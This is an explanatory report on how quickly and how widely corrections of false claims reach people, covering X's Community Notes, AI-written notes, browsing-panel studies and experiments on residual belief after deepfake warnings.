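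Suppose a post reaches half of its remaining audience every hour, and a correction note appears after four hours. By then, 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%, of the audience has seen the post without the note. Another post takes 12 hours to reach half its audience and gets its note then, so 50% have seen it without the note. The second note took three times as long to appear but was in time for a much larger share of its post's audience.

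Renault and colleagues used retweets to estimate how a post's reach grows over time. About half of a post's retweets came within 5 hours and 80% within 16. The average note appeared after about 15 hours, when a post already had nearly 80% of its retweets. Others have since cited this figure as a share of the audience, but retweets are only a proxy for readers. The figure also combines an average delay with an average retweet curve. Renault and colleagues point out that highly visible posts get their notes sooner, so the share of all readers who missed a correction may be lower.

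Chuai and colleagues compared when individual notes appeared with a post's half-life, the time a post takes to collect half of the reposts it gets in its first 36 hours. Only 13.5% of the notes that were ever displayed had appeared by 5.75 hours, and the earliest took 74 minutes. An earlier version of the paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), gives a half-life of 5.75 hours for posts that never displayed a note and 6.25 hours for those that did. Slightly more than 13.5% of the notes may therefore have appeared before their own posts reached their half-life. Notes reduce reposting once they appear, but most appear after the busiest period.

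### Counting posts that never get a note

All the medians in the table leave out posts that never displayed a note. Chuai and colleagues report the figures needed to include them. Of the 237,180 English-language posts in their sample for which contributors had proposed notes, only 36,082 displayed one. The other 201,098 are censored cases.

The latest posts date from 11 June 2024, and Chuai and colleagues downloaded the notes on 14 July, so they could observe every post for at least 33 days. That is much longer than most delays, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate will be close to the simple share of posts corrected by each point in time.

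| Time since the post appeared | Share corrected, counting only posts that eventually displayed a note | Share corrected, counting all posts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| 5.75 hours | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| 18.1 hours | 50% | 7.6% |
| End of observation | 100% | 15.2% |

With all posts included, the curve levels off with about 85% of them uncorrected, so the median is no longer 18.1 hours and cannot be calculated from the data. Researchers can report only that the median time to correction exceeds the observation period.

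Contributors also propose notes on opinions, jokes and accurate claims, so some of the uncorrected posts did not need a note. Even if every displayed note was justified, at least half of the posts that needed a note went without one, unless fewer than about 72,000 of the 237,180 posts (30%) needed one. Contributors' objections are a poor guide to which posts to exclude, because Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that posts on which someone had objected that no note was needed had about three times the odds of displaying one.

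Other samples show similar coverage. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever received a helpful one, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' counts imply 10.5%. Neither figure includes false posts on which nobody proposed a note.

### Notes written by AI

In the second half of 2025, X began letting automated accounts propose Community Notes. These accounts cannot rate notes, so human contributors still decide which ones appear. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) identified 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes it examined, or 7.4%. Their share of displayed notes then grew quickly. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

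AI can nearly eliminate the time needed to write a note. Fu and colleagues' experimental system produced a draft in under two minutes on average, though it worked from posts that users had already flagged and did not submit its notes to X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which describes tools for AI writers on X, also reports speed gains from AI notes in actual use.

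Automating the writing stage alone would not be enough, because rating is still slow. Even if every health post had a draft note within two minutes, the typical verdict would still arrive after the 5.75-hour half-life if ratings took the median of 6.4 to 7.3 hours that Fu and colleagues found. Earlier drafts might shorten the rating stage, though, by attracting ratings while the post is still popular.

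AI notes are more likely than human notes to be displayed. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes were rated helpful, more than double the rate for human notes. But Columbia Journalism Review found that contributors judged AI and human notes helpful about equally often. The two results may be compatible, because R Street's rate includes all notes, while the Review considered only notes that had received a verdict. AI notes may do better mainly because they are more likely to receive a verdict.

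The choice of posts could also explain some of the difference, since an AI writer might pick easier cases. Li and Bakker (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* by comparing notes on the same posts. Over three months their system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human ones using 108,169 ratings. Raters with different political viewpoints rated the AI notes more positively than the human ones.

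AI can write a growing share of notes without more false posts being corrected, because human contributions may be shrinking. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that the share of notes published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, before AI writers arrived. Having a first note published makes contributors 5% more likely to write another, so competition from AI could discourage them further. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes a substantial fall in proposed notes after X introduced its chatbot Grok, though the underlying research does not establish that Grok caused it. The share of misleading posts that display a note is a better measure of coverage than the share of notes written by AI.

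AI notes also contain errors. Columbia Journalism Review found one that placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another that called the sitting president a private citizen. Contributors kept both off the site.

Human raters can approve flawed notes, though. Wu and colleagues checked the relevance, accuracy and helpfulness of human-written notes that contributors had rated helpful, and only 73% passed. The exact figure is uncertain because AI models did the checking, but Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. This is a particular concern with AI writers, which produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate.

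### When everyone sees the same AI verdict

A platform could avoid the wait for ratings by attaching an AI verdict to each post immediately. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when many people rely on the same verdict. In its model, people judge a news story one after another. Each person has a private impression that is correct with probability q, and sees the earlier judgments and an AI verdict that is correct with probability α.

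A signal with accuracy p carries evidence of weight log(p / (1 − p)). If α is at least as high as q, the AI verdict is worth at least as much as one person's impression, so the first person follows the AI. That judgment tells the second person nothing new about the story, and the second person follows the AI too. Hundreds of people can end up agreeing without adding any evidence of their own. If α is lower than q, some early impressions still enter the public record. Lu and colleagues derive the probability that the group settles on the right answer:

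| | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the AI (α ≥ q) | 1 | 0 |
| Early impressions still count (α < q) | q / (1 − q + q²) | q² / (1 − q + q²) |

For q = 0.7, the second row gives 89% and 62%. With stronger reliance, the group keeps all of the AI's correct verdicts instead of 89% of them, but corrects none of its mistakes instead of 62%. At this value of q, following the AI produces more right answers overall only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. People may also follow a less accurate AI, because they act on how accurate they believe it to be.

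Lu and colleagues compared the model with an earlier experiment, in which groups of 11 people judged news stories in turn. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, so perfectly calibrated participants would have followed the AI. But when people saw the AI's verdict after forming their own impression, they gave it about half as much weight as that impression on average. They still gave it as much weight as three or four earlier participants' judgments, and a minority relied on it enough to follow it immediately.

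Community Notes uses an algorithm that looks for agreement across viewpoints. The model does not describe this system, but it suggests a risk if a few AI systems supply most of the notes or if raters consult the same chatbot before voting. Agreement among people with opposing politics is good evidence if they checked a claim independently, but much weaker evidence if they all relied on one source.

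Instant AI verdicts would reduce the time to visible correction to almost nothing, but they would also make wrong corrections harder to reverse. In the model, as long as people still weigh their own impressions, groups take longer to agree when the AI is wrong. Slow agreement may therefore be a sign of a wrong verdict, and Lu and colleagues suggest sending those stories to an expert.

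## Correction reach: how many of the people exposed see the correction

Correction reach is the share of people who saw a false claim who also see its correction. A correction can appear within minutes and still miss most of them. Researchers cannot calculate correction reach from the sizes of the claim's audience and the correction's audience, because it depends on how much the two overlap.

### Why view counts are not enough

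Let E be the set of people who saw the claim and C the set who saw the correction. Then:

- Correction reach = |E ∩ C| / |E|
- Audience ratio = |C| / |E|

Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 see a false claim that the tap water is unsafe and 900 read a fact-check of it. The audience ratio is 90%, but the correction reach could be anywhere from 0 to 90%, depending on how many people saw both. If only 20 did, the correction reach is 2%. Leaflets handed to 900 residents at random would have reached about 9% of those who saw the claim.

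Platforms also tend to publish views, not people. A hundred people who each open a fact-check nine times produce the same 900 views.

A study of only fact-checked claims will find a higher correction reach than a study of all claims, because it leaves out claims that nobody corrects, which have a reach of zero. For example, if fact-checked claims account for half of all exposures and their corrections reach 10% of the people exposed, but the other claims are never corrected, the reach across all claims is 5%.

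### What browsing histories show

To measure the overlap directly, researchers need to know what the same individuals saw. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler's *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* used browsing data from 7 October to 14 November 2016 for 2,525 Americans who had let the survey firm YouGov record the pages they visited on their computers. An estimated 44.3% of adults visited an untrustworthy website in that time, 25.3% visited one of four major fact-checking sites, and 18.6% did both.

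By these figures, 42% of visitors to untrustworthy sites also saw a fact-check, compared with 12% of everyone else, so fact-checks seem to have reached the right audience. But a fact-check of one claim does little for a reader who saw a different one. Only 111 people in the sample had read an article that the researchers could match to a fact-check debunking it, and three of them (2.7%) had read that fact-check. With so few readers, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%, still far below 42%.

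*Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018), an earlier version of the study, used a narrower list of sites and found no one who had read the matching fact-check. Distrust may be part of the reason. Among people who had heard of fact-checking, 63% viewed it favourably, compared with 48% of those who visited fake news sites. Readers also rarely looked for more information. In the later version, Google appeared among the next pages opened after 2.0% of visits to untrustworthy sites, half the rate after visits to hard news sites.

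These data leave out browsing on phones and anything people read inside a Facebook feed. They also count only visits to dedicated fact-checking sites, so someone who learned the truth from a newspaper or a friend is recorded as unreached.

A newer study by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, uses a much broader definition of a correction, counting articles that challenged claims of widespread election fraud with facts and evidence. The researchers examined the browsing of 1,596 Americans around the 2020 election and 1,518 around the 2022 midterms, and used a language model to identify these articles. In the 2020 period, 45% of Biden supporters and 36% of Trump supporters saw at least one such article. In 2022 the figures were 24% and 19%. Participants rarely saw formal fact-checks.

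The 36% is much higher than Guess and colleagues' 2.7% largely because one article on the subject over several months is enough to count, whether or not it addresses the particular claim the reader had seen. The 36% is also not strictly correction reach, because the denominator is all Trump supporters, not just those exposed to a fraud claim. Many of them probably heard such claims on television or social media, which the browsing data exclude.

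The two groups' exposure differed more than the percentages suggest. Biden supporters saw an average of 14.3 articles challenging fraud claims in 2020, against 3.5 for Trump supporters, although a few very heavy readers inflate both averages. The two groups read similar amounts of news overall, but Trump supporters read less about election fraud, and what they did read came more often from outlets that seldom challenged the claims. Within any one outlet, the two groups saw a fairly similar mix of articles. Publishing more corrections in outlets that already carry plenty of them would therefore do little to increase reach.

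On social media, researchers can often see who shared a correction but not who read it. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) followed 135 rumours about the 2022 midterms on Twitter. Fact-checkers had addressed 63 of them. Even for those 63, only 12,510 posts linked to a fact-check, compared with more than a million other posts about the rumours. Right-leaning users wrote 74% of the posts about right-leaning rumours but only 10% of the posts sharing fact-checks of them.

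Replies crossed party lines more often than other posts did. Of the replies containing a fact-check, 43% came from left-leaning users answering right-leaning ones. The sharing figures show that the two conversations were largely separate, but they cannot show what fraction of readers saw both.

### Attaching the correction to the claim

X's Community Notes avoid much of this mismatch, because anyone who sees a post after its note appears can see the correction too. The most detailed study of what happens after a note appears is Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them (16.9%).

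To estimate the effect of a note, researchers need to know how the same post would have spread without it. Slaughter and colleagues built a "synthetic control" for each noted post:

1. They took posts with a proposed note that never appeared, and recorded the views, likes, replies and reposts of each over time.
2. They gave these posts weights so that their weighted average closely followed the noted post's history before its note appeared.
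3. They used the same weighted average, with a statistical adjustment for imperfect matches, to estimate how the noted post would have continued without a note.
4. They subtracted this estimate from what actually happened over the next 48 hours.

The researchers checked their method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did. The method correctly showed no effect in the hour before the note actually appeared.

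The researchers published the corrected figures below after fixing a software error that had changed the average effects by no more than 8%. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life | Share of the expected total that came before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 75% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 70% |
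| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 68% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 59% |

The two reductions answer different questions. The 46.1% is the effect of a displayed note on the reposts still to come, so it is the figure to use when judging whether notes persuade people not to share. The 11.6% compares the post's total reposts with the total it would have had without a note. It includes the reposts that happened while contributors were still writing and rating the note, so it is the better measure of what the system achieves for the posts it corrects. They are linked by a simple formula:

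Whole-life reduction = reduction after the note × share of the expected total still to come

When the average note appeared, only a quarter of the expected reposts were still to come, compared with 41% of views. 46.1% of that quarter is about 11.6% of all expected reposts. Because views arrive later than reposts, estimates based on repost timing overstate how much of the audience has already seen the post when a note appears.

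Reposts fell much more than views, partly because people who read a note have already seen the post. Renault and colleagues point out that X's algorithm did not automatically show posts with notes to fewer people. Views fell mainly because fewer people shared the posts.

Posts that received a note within 12 hours had 24.9% fewer reposts over their lifetimes, while those that waited more than 47 hours had 0.1% fewer. Notes that cited altered media were also among those with the largest effects, which is encouraging for correcting AI-generated images and video. Both findings are associations, though, and the posts date from early 2023, before today's video generators. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that most research on Community Notes still concerns text.

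### Reduced spread and correction reach

The averages reported in the same study imply that a noted post received about 1.71 million views before its note appeared and 1.02 million in the 48 hours afterwards. By this rough estimate, about 37% of views came with the note displayed. The note also prevented around 160,000 further views.

This 37% is probably the best available figure for the reach of notes on posts that receive them, but it counts views instead of people, and some people who see a post do not read the note beneath it. It also excludes the 33,321 posts on which no note appeared. Nobody knows how many of those were misleading, so the reach across all misleading posts could be much lower.

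A note can reduce the spread of a claim without reaching anyone who has already seen it. In fact, stopping the spread can lower the reach. Suppose 600 people have seen a post when its note appears, and 400 more would see it if the note had no effect:

- If all 400 still see the post, the note reaches 400 of 1,000 people, or 40%.
- If the note halves the remaining audience, it reaches 200 of 800, or 25%.
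- If nobody sees the post again, it reaches none of 600, or 0%.

The last outcome is the best for the public because nobody new sees the claim, yet it has the lowest correction reach. In all three cases, 600 people saw the claim uncorrected. Studies should report that number alongside the percentage.

Chuai and colleagues found that users deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note, compared with 9.8% of posts without one. Deleting a post stops it from spreading but also removes the note, so earlier viewers who return will find neither.

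The spread of a claim and the reach of its correction can also rise together. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes added more than 47 hours after posting increased a post's subsequent views by 13.6% and replies by 27.0%. A late note may draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading. The additional viewers see the correction, but many of them might otherwise never have seen the claim.

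### Why studies of notes give different answers

Published estimates of how Community Notes affect sharing range from no detectable effect to a reduction of more than 60%. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that retweets and likes on misleading posts fell after X made notes visible across the United States in October 2022 and worldwide that December. The study covered posts from July 2021 to April 2023.

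| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X's own experiment, at the programme's launch | Users who could see notes and users who could not | 25–34% less likely to like or repost |
| Chuai and colleagues, roll-out study | Misleading posts before and after notes became widely visible | No detectable reduction |
| Renault and colleagues | Posts whose notes scored just above and just below the display threshold | 49.1% fewer retweets after the note; 16–21% fewer overall |
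| Chuai and colleagues, study of 237,677 posts | Posts with a displayed note and similar posts without one | 62.0% fewer reposts after the note |
| Slaughter and colleagues | Each noted post and its synthetic control | 46.1% fewer reposts after the note; 11.6% fewer overall |

The roll-out study measures the effect of the whole programme, including the many misleading posts that never displayed a note. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, 16.9% of posts received a note, and those posts lost 11.6% of their reposts. If noted and un-noted posts were equally popular, the average loss across the sample would be about 2%. An effect that small is easy to miss when comparing different months with different news. The roll-out study also compared posts that displayed a note with posts that did not, but it used each post's final totals, which, as Renault and colleagues point out, combine sharing from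 before and after the note.

The gap between 62.0% and 46.1% mostly disappears when the studies are compared over the same months. Chuai and colleagues' estimates for March to June 2023 range from 45.6% to 55.2%, close to Slaughter and colleagues' figure for that period. Their overall average is higher because the estimated effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first month to 70.5% after 21 months. The agreement between two different methods over the same months is good evidence that notes cut later sharing by about half.

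Timing probably explains much of the difference between the whole-life estimates of 11.6% and 16–21%. The median note took about 23 hours to appear in Slaughter and colleagues' sample and 14.3 hours in Renault and colleagues' data.

X's experiment gives a smaller effect partly because it measured individual decisions. Suppose a note makes each person 30% less likely to repost. Direct reposts fall by 30%, but reposts of those reposts fall by 51%, since each requires two people to share. An experiment that assigns users at random cannot easily measure this knock-on effect, because the two groups see each other's posts. Slaughter and colleagues also found that noted posts had shorter chains of reposts, even compared with un-noted posts that grew by the same amount. This may mean that notes influence people who come across a post through others more than they influence the original poster's followers.

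### Later posts by the same author

Notes would do more good if people posted more carefully after receiving one. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, using 19,854 accounts and 11.9 million posts. They compared users' posting in the four weeks before and after a note appeared with posting over the same period by users who had written similar posts but whose proposed notes never appeared.

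After a first correction, authors posted about as much as before. The estimated change was −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%), so a large average reduction is unlikely. The number of misleading posts did not detectably fall either. According to a review by Mohammadi and colleagues, an earlier study by Borwankar and colleagues had found that users posted less after receiving notes.

Accounts that a GPT model rated in the most misleading quarter before the correction were an exception to the average, posting 10.2% more afterwards. There was weaker evidence that they also produced 8.3% more misleading posts. Correcting one post therefore does not remove the need to correct later ones, and people who saw the first correction may not see the next.

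### Audiences that platform counts miss

A note's view count covers one post, but a false claim usually has many copies. Slaughter and colleagues report that X now automatically adds notes to posts containing images or links that appeared in other noted posts. This should increase reach on X, although a reworded claim has no image or link to match. A screenshot posted on another platform does not carry the note. If a claim gets a million views on X, 37% of them with a note, and another million elsewhere with no correction, the correction reaches 18.5% of all views.

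Correction reach is even harder to measure in private messages, because researchers cannot see how many people received a claim or its correction. Some fact-checkers run tiplines, which are phone numbers where people can forward suspicious messages. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024) compares the messages sent to three WhatsApp tiplines and measures how much their users overlap. Tiplines can show which claims are circulating in private, but only when a recipient is suspicious enough to report them. A hundred reports could come from a rumour that reached a thousand people or a million. Fact-checkers can reply to the person who forwarded a message, but they do not know who else received it.

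Note counts also leave out corrections in replies. Zhang and colleagues found that popular posts attract many more fact-checking comments, but that these make up a slightly smaller share of the discussion. On posts by verified authors, 16.3% of comments before the note were fact-checks, compared with 19.4% on posts by other authors. To estimate how many readers saw a fact-checking comment, a researcher would need to know who opened the thread and how far they scrolled.

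The largest known gap is among people who saw a post before its note appeared, who account for about 63% of views in the estimate above. Some will see the post again or read about the correction elsewhere. Counting them requires records that follow individuals over time, like the browsing panels, but including social media feeds. A platform could also use its viewing logs to send the correction to everyone who had seen the post, and report how many opened it.

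Chatbots create an even larger gap, because each answer goes privately to one person. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same false account of a politician's arrest, and the company fixes the error a week later. Anyone who asks from then on gets the right answer, and a test of the chatbot would show a complete recovery. But there is no public post where the first 10,000 people could later see a correction. They learn the truth only if they ask again, hear it elsewhere or receive a message from the company. Outsiders cannot even count the people exposed, because only the company has records of who received the false answer.

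## Residual belief after a correction

Some people still believe a false claim after reading a correction. Psychologists measure this residual belief, meaning belief above the baseline, in experiments where everyone in the corrected group sees the correction, so the results don't depend on how many people a correction reaches.

These experiments regularly produce the continued influence effect: corrected information still affects people's reasoning, sometimes even when they can recall the correction.

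### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave American students a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, describe the materials, which they translated for a French replication. In the story, the fire may have started with a short circuit in a closet. The students read in the sixth message that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, then read a correction in the thirteenth that it had been empty. They then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas.

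Students who read the false message and its correction relied on the paint and gas more often than students who read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well.

A complete version of the experiment needs three groups:

- N never sees the false claim, and gives the baseline
- U sees the claim but no correction, and gives the claim's full effect
- C sees the claim and then the correction

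The difference between C and U measures how much the correction reduced belief in the falsehood, and the difference between C and N measures how much of that belief remains. Many experiments include only two of the groups, so they can measure only one of these effects.

The replication shows why the baseline matters. Its 44 French-speaking participants answered six questions by dividing ten points among four possible explanations, so the false claim could receive up to 60 points. People who had read the claim and its correction gave it 21.7 points on average, and people who had never read the claim (group N) gave it 15.8. Some answers that fit the claim, such as that the explosions happened in the storage closet, were reasonable guesses for anyone. Without group N, a researcher might have attributed all 21.7 points to the false claim, which accounted for only 5.9. Laurent and colleagues had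 no group U, so they could not tell how much the correction had achieved.

Most corrections repeat the claim, which also makes it harder to find people who have never encountered it. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) ran two experiments with a total of 323 people. One group read about the paint and gas only in the message denying that they had been there, yet relied on them about as much as people who had read the original claim and its correction. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that a denial can itself produce continued influence. Laurent and colleagues object that the lack of a difference could equally mean the correction had removed the original claim's influence.

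Neither experiment included people who had never been told about the paint and gas, because Connor Desai and Reimers thought such people would rarely mention them. That is plausible when people write their own answers, but when the French replication offered paint and gas as an option, people who had never read the claim gave it about a quarter of their points.

### Why corrected claims keep their influence

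One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in readers' account of the fire, because it removes the cause without supplying another. In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that discredited information kept influencing people's inferences when it had supplied a cause, but not when the story had mentioned it only in passing.

If the gap is the problem, giving people a replacement cause should help. In two earlier experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers told some participants that the closet had been empty and that the fire was arson. This clearly reduced reliance on the paint and gas, whether people wrote their own answers or divided points among options. A correction without a replacement cause did so only for written answers. But the experiments had only 78 and 75 participants, and the direct comparison between the two kinds of correction was inconclusive.

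Another explanation is that people may remember both the claim and its correction, but a question about explosions reminds them of the gas cylinders and not of the message that ruled them out. This would explain why a denial alone had as much influence as the original claim, even though people who read only the denial had no reason to build an account around the paint and gas. Johnson and Seifert, in *Memory and Discredited Information*, describe an older view, in which people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives and cannot trace and revise them all.

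People may also distrust the correction. Researchers need to distinguish this from the other explanations because a clearer or more memorable correction from the same source might not help.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, found that explaining the effect to people in detail beforehand reduced their reliance on outdated information but did not end it. Corrections to fabricated media may be especially likely to leave gaps in people's account of events, because viewers can learn from a label that a video is AI-generated, but usually not what really happened.

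### Calculating the residual share

If N, U and C now stand for the average belief in each group, then:

- Full effect of the claim = U − N
- Correction effect = U − C
- Residual belief = C − N
- Residual share = (C − N) / (U − N)

The correction effect and the residual belief add up to the full effect. A residual share of 0 means the correction returned belief to the baseline, 1 means it had no effect, and a share above 1 means it backfired. The remaining share on a recovery curve has a similar formula, but it follows a population over time, while the residual share compares separate groups at one time.

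Experiment 2 of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) included all three groups. In April 2023, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. For the deepfake version, the researchers replaced the actor's face with another man's. In the control version, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

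The average was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 when a warning said that the video had been identified as a deepfake. The full effect was 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43 points, and the residual belief was 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91 points, or about 37% of the full effect.

The 37% figure describes a shift in an average, not the share of people who still believed the video. The shift could come from everyone moving part of the way or from some people not moving at all. Clark and Lewandowsky also counted the participants who rated Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason. These participants made up 10.4% of the control group, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning and 47.1% of those who saw it flagged, which gives a residual share of 48%. Both figures are correct, so a study needs to state which scale it used.

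The 37% is also imprecise, because only 34 people saw the flagged deepfake. The reported test statistics imply that the 95% confidence interval for the residual belief is about 0.2 to 1.6 points. Even if the full effect were known exactly, the residual share could be from about 9% to 66%.

Participants saw the warning before the video, so they never had a chance to believe the confession and then change their minds. The experiment therefore measures how well a warning limits a fake's effect, which is closer to resistance than to recovery. Someone who reads a Community Note a day after seeing a post, by contrast, has had time to believe it.

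Some of the residual belief came from people who recognised the fake. Of those who received either kind of warning, 47 said the deepfake was fake, but 21 of them still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Their average rating was 0.43, against −0.29 in the control group. Distrust of the warning therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

Part of the 37% may reflect how participants understood the task. Carter was a fictional character in a fictional deepfake, and people may have judged him as they would a film character, by what he did on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in the written explanations but do not rule it out. If it happened, the figure for a deepfake of a real politician could be lower.

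Their other two experiments do not allow the same calculation. The first had no group that saw the deepfake without a warning. The third, in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, had no control group, so it is impossible to tell from a rating above zero how much belief the fake added.

### The cost to true beliefs

A warning can also lower residual belief by making people cynical, so Clark and Lewandowsky showed other participants a genuine recording of the actor giving the same confession, with or without the warning. They also tested a generic warning that deepfake videos exist. The percentages below are calculated from the reported averages and the control group's −0.29.

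| Warning | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Share of effect remaining | Average guilt rating, genuine video | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 100% | 2.18 | 100% |
| Generic | 0.73 | 42% | 1.49 | 72% |
| Specific | 0.62 | 37% | 1.29 | 64% |

The specific warning wrongly called the genuine video a deepfake, and the video lost more than a third of its effect. The participants responded reasonably to a false warning. A politician who dismisses a real recording as fake hopes people will discount it in the same way.

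The generic warning was true, but it reduced the genuine video's effect by 28%. It did not make people noticeably more likely to say that either video was fake, so they seem to have become more cautious about what they saw without deciding it was false. Judged by residual share alone, this warning looks almost as good as the specific one.

Both warnings lowered ratings more for the deepfake than for the genuine video, but the groups were too small to establish that the difference was real. In the third experiment, falsely flagging the influencer's genuine confession reduced belief in it from 2.00 to 1.56, a drop that was not statistically significant.

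Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a platform shows the generic warning before 100 equally popular videos, five of them deepfakes. If the averages from Experiment 2 applied, the warning would lower belief by 1.41 points for each fake and 0.69 points for each genuine video. In total, it would remove about 7 points of false belief and 66 points of true belief. It would remove more false belief than true belief only if about a third or more of the videos were fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings altogether.

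The accuracy of specific flags depends on whoever applies them. A video detector with the error rate NewsGuard found for image detectors would wrongly flag 120 of 900 genuine videos. Even if it caught all 100 fakes mixed in with them, its flags would reduce false belief by 152 points and true belief by 107 points.

Labels can also make unlabelled falsehoods more convincing, because people may assume that someone has checked everything without a label. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. A full test of a labelling system would therefore measure belief in both true and false items, with and without labels.

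### Discrediting the speaker as well

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning works better alongside another reason for doubt, in two experiments with 1,250 people each in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. All except a control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had recognised the driver as a local politician, Christian Whittaker. Before watching, half of the viewers read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was likely to be false.

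The first experiment varied the woman's accent. British participants rated Whittaker as more guilty when the woman had an Indian accent than when she had a British one. Spearing and colleagues had expected the Indian accent to make her less credible, because earlier research had found a bias against foreign accents. One possible explanation for the result is that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when they know the accent well.

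In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction each lowered the guilt ratings, but together they removed only about half of the effect the deepfake had when the witness seemed credible and there was no warning. The warning lowered ratings less when the voiceover had already discredited the witness, perhaps because people who doubted the accusation had less belief to lose.

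These experiments had far more participants than Clark and Lewandowsky's, so they are stronger evidence that a flagged deepfake still influences people. They do not confirm the 37% figure, because they used a witness's accusation instead of a confession and asked different questions. They also share the problem that both the deepfake and the case were fictional.

The warning also made people trust the voiceover less, so doubt about a fake can spread to the information that accompanies it. Discrediting the speaker is a more obvious problem outside the laboratory, because the person shown in a deepfake never said the words and attacking their character would add to the harm. Spearing and colleagues present the manipulation as a way to study how warnings work and do not recommend it as a remedy.

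### Belief, inference, attitude and behaviour

A correction can work on one kind of response and fail on another. Responses to the Carter video could include a belief about whether it is fake, an inference that Carter took a bribe, an attitude about his fitness for office, and behaviour such as voting against him.

Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, with 175 participants, measured the first three. Of the 75 people who saw the flagged deepfake, 52 (69%) said it was fake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. A study that measured only whether people thought the video was fake would have missed this and might have judged the warning a success. Compared with the control group, people who saw the flagged deepfake rated Carter 1.27 points more likely to be guilty. His reputation suffered by a similar amount, as they rated him 1.32 points less suitable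 for a public position.

Attitudes sometimes recover more fully than this. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which corrections often eliminated the effect of false information on people's impressions of someone. Those studies typically used several loose descriptions of a person's behaviour. An accusation about a specific incident may be harder to discard because doing so leaves open the question of who did it.

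Researchers know least about behaviour. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies, published up to April 2024, of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. The outcomes were mostly ratings of credibility, attitudes and intentions to share, and most studies recorded them immediately after people had watched the video. Many studies did not compare the deepfake with the same falsehood in text or another format, so they could not show that the deepfake was more persuasive. Ching and colleagues judged the early evidence on that point inconclusive.

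Intentions are an imperfect measure of actions, and they can also differ from beliefs. Clark and Lewandowsky cite work by Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) in which labeling content as AI-generated reduced belief in it but had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with it. Studies of Community Notes record actual reposts but not what people believed.

### The dispute over average effects

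Researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis to find out how well corrections work in general. The experiments use different scales, so the researchers convert each result to an effect size, usually d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

In a 2017 meta-analysis, Chan, Jones, Jamieson and Albarracín reported large correction effects, with d between 1.14 and 1.33. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a second meta-analysis, covering only claims relevant to science, and concluded in the abstract that attempts to debunk them were, on average, "not successful". If that meant corrections had no effect, it would be a serious problem for fact-checking on subjects such as vaccines and climate change.

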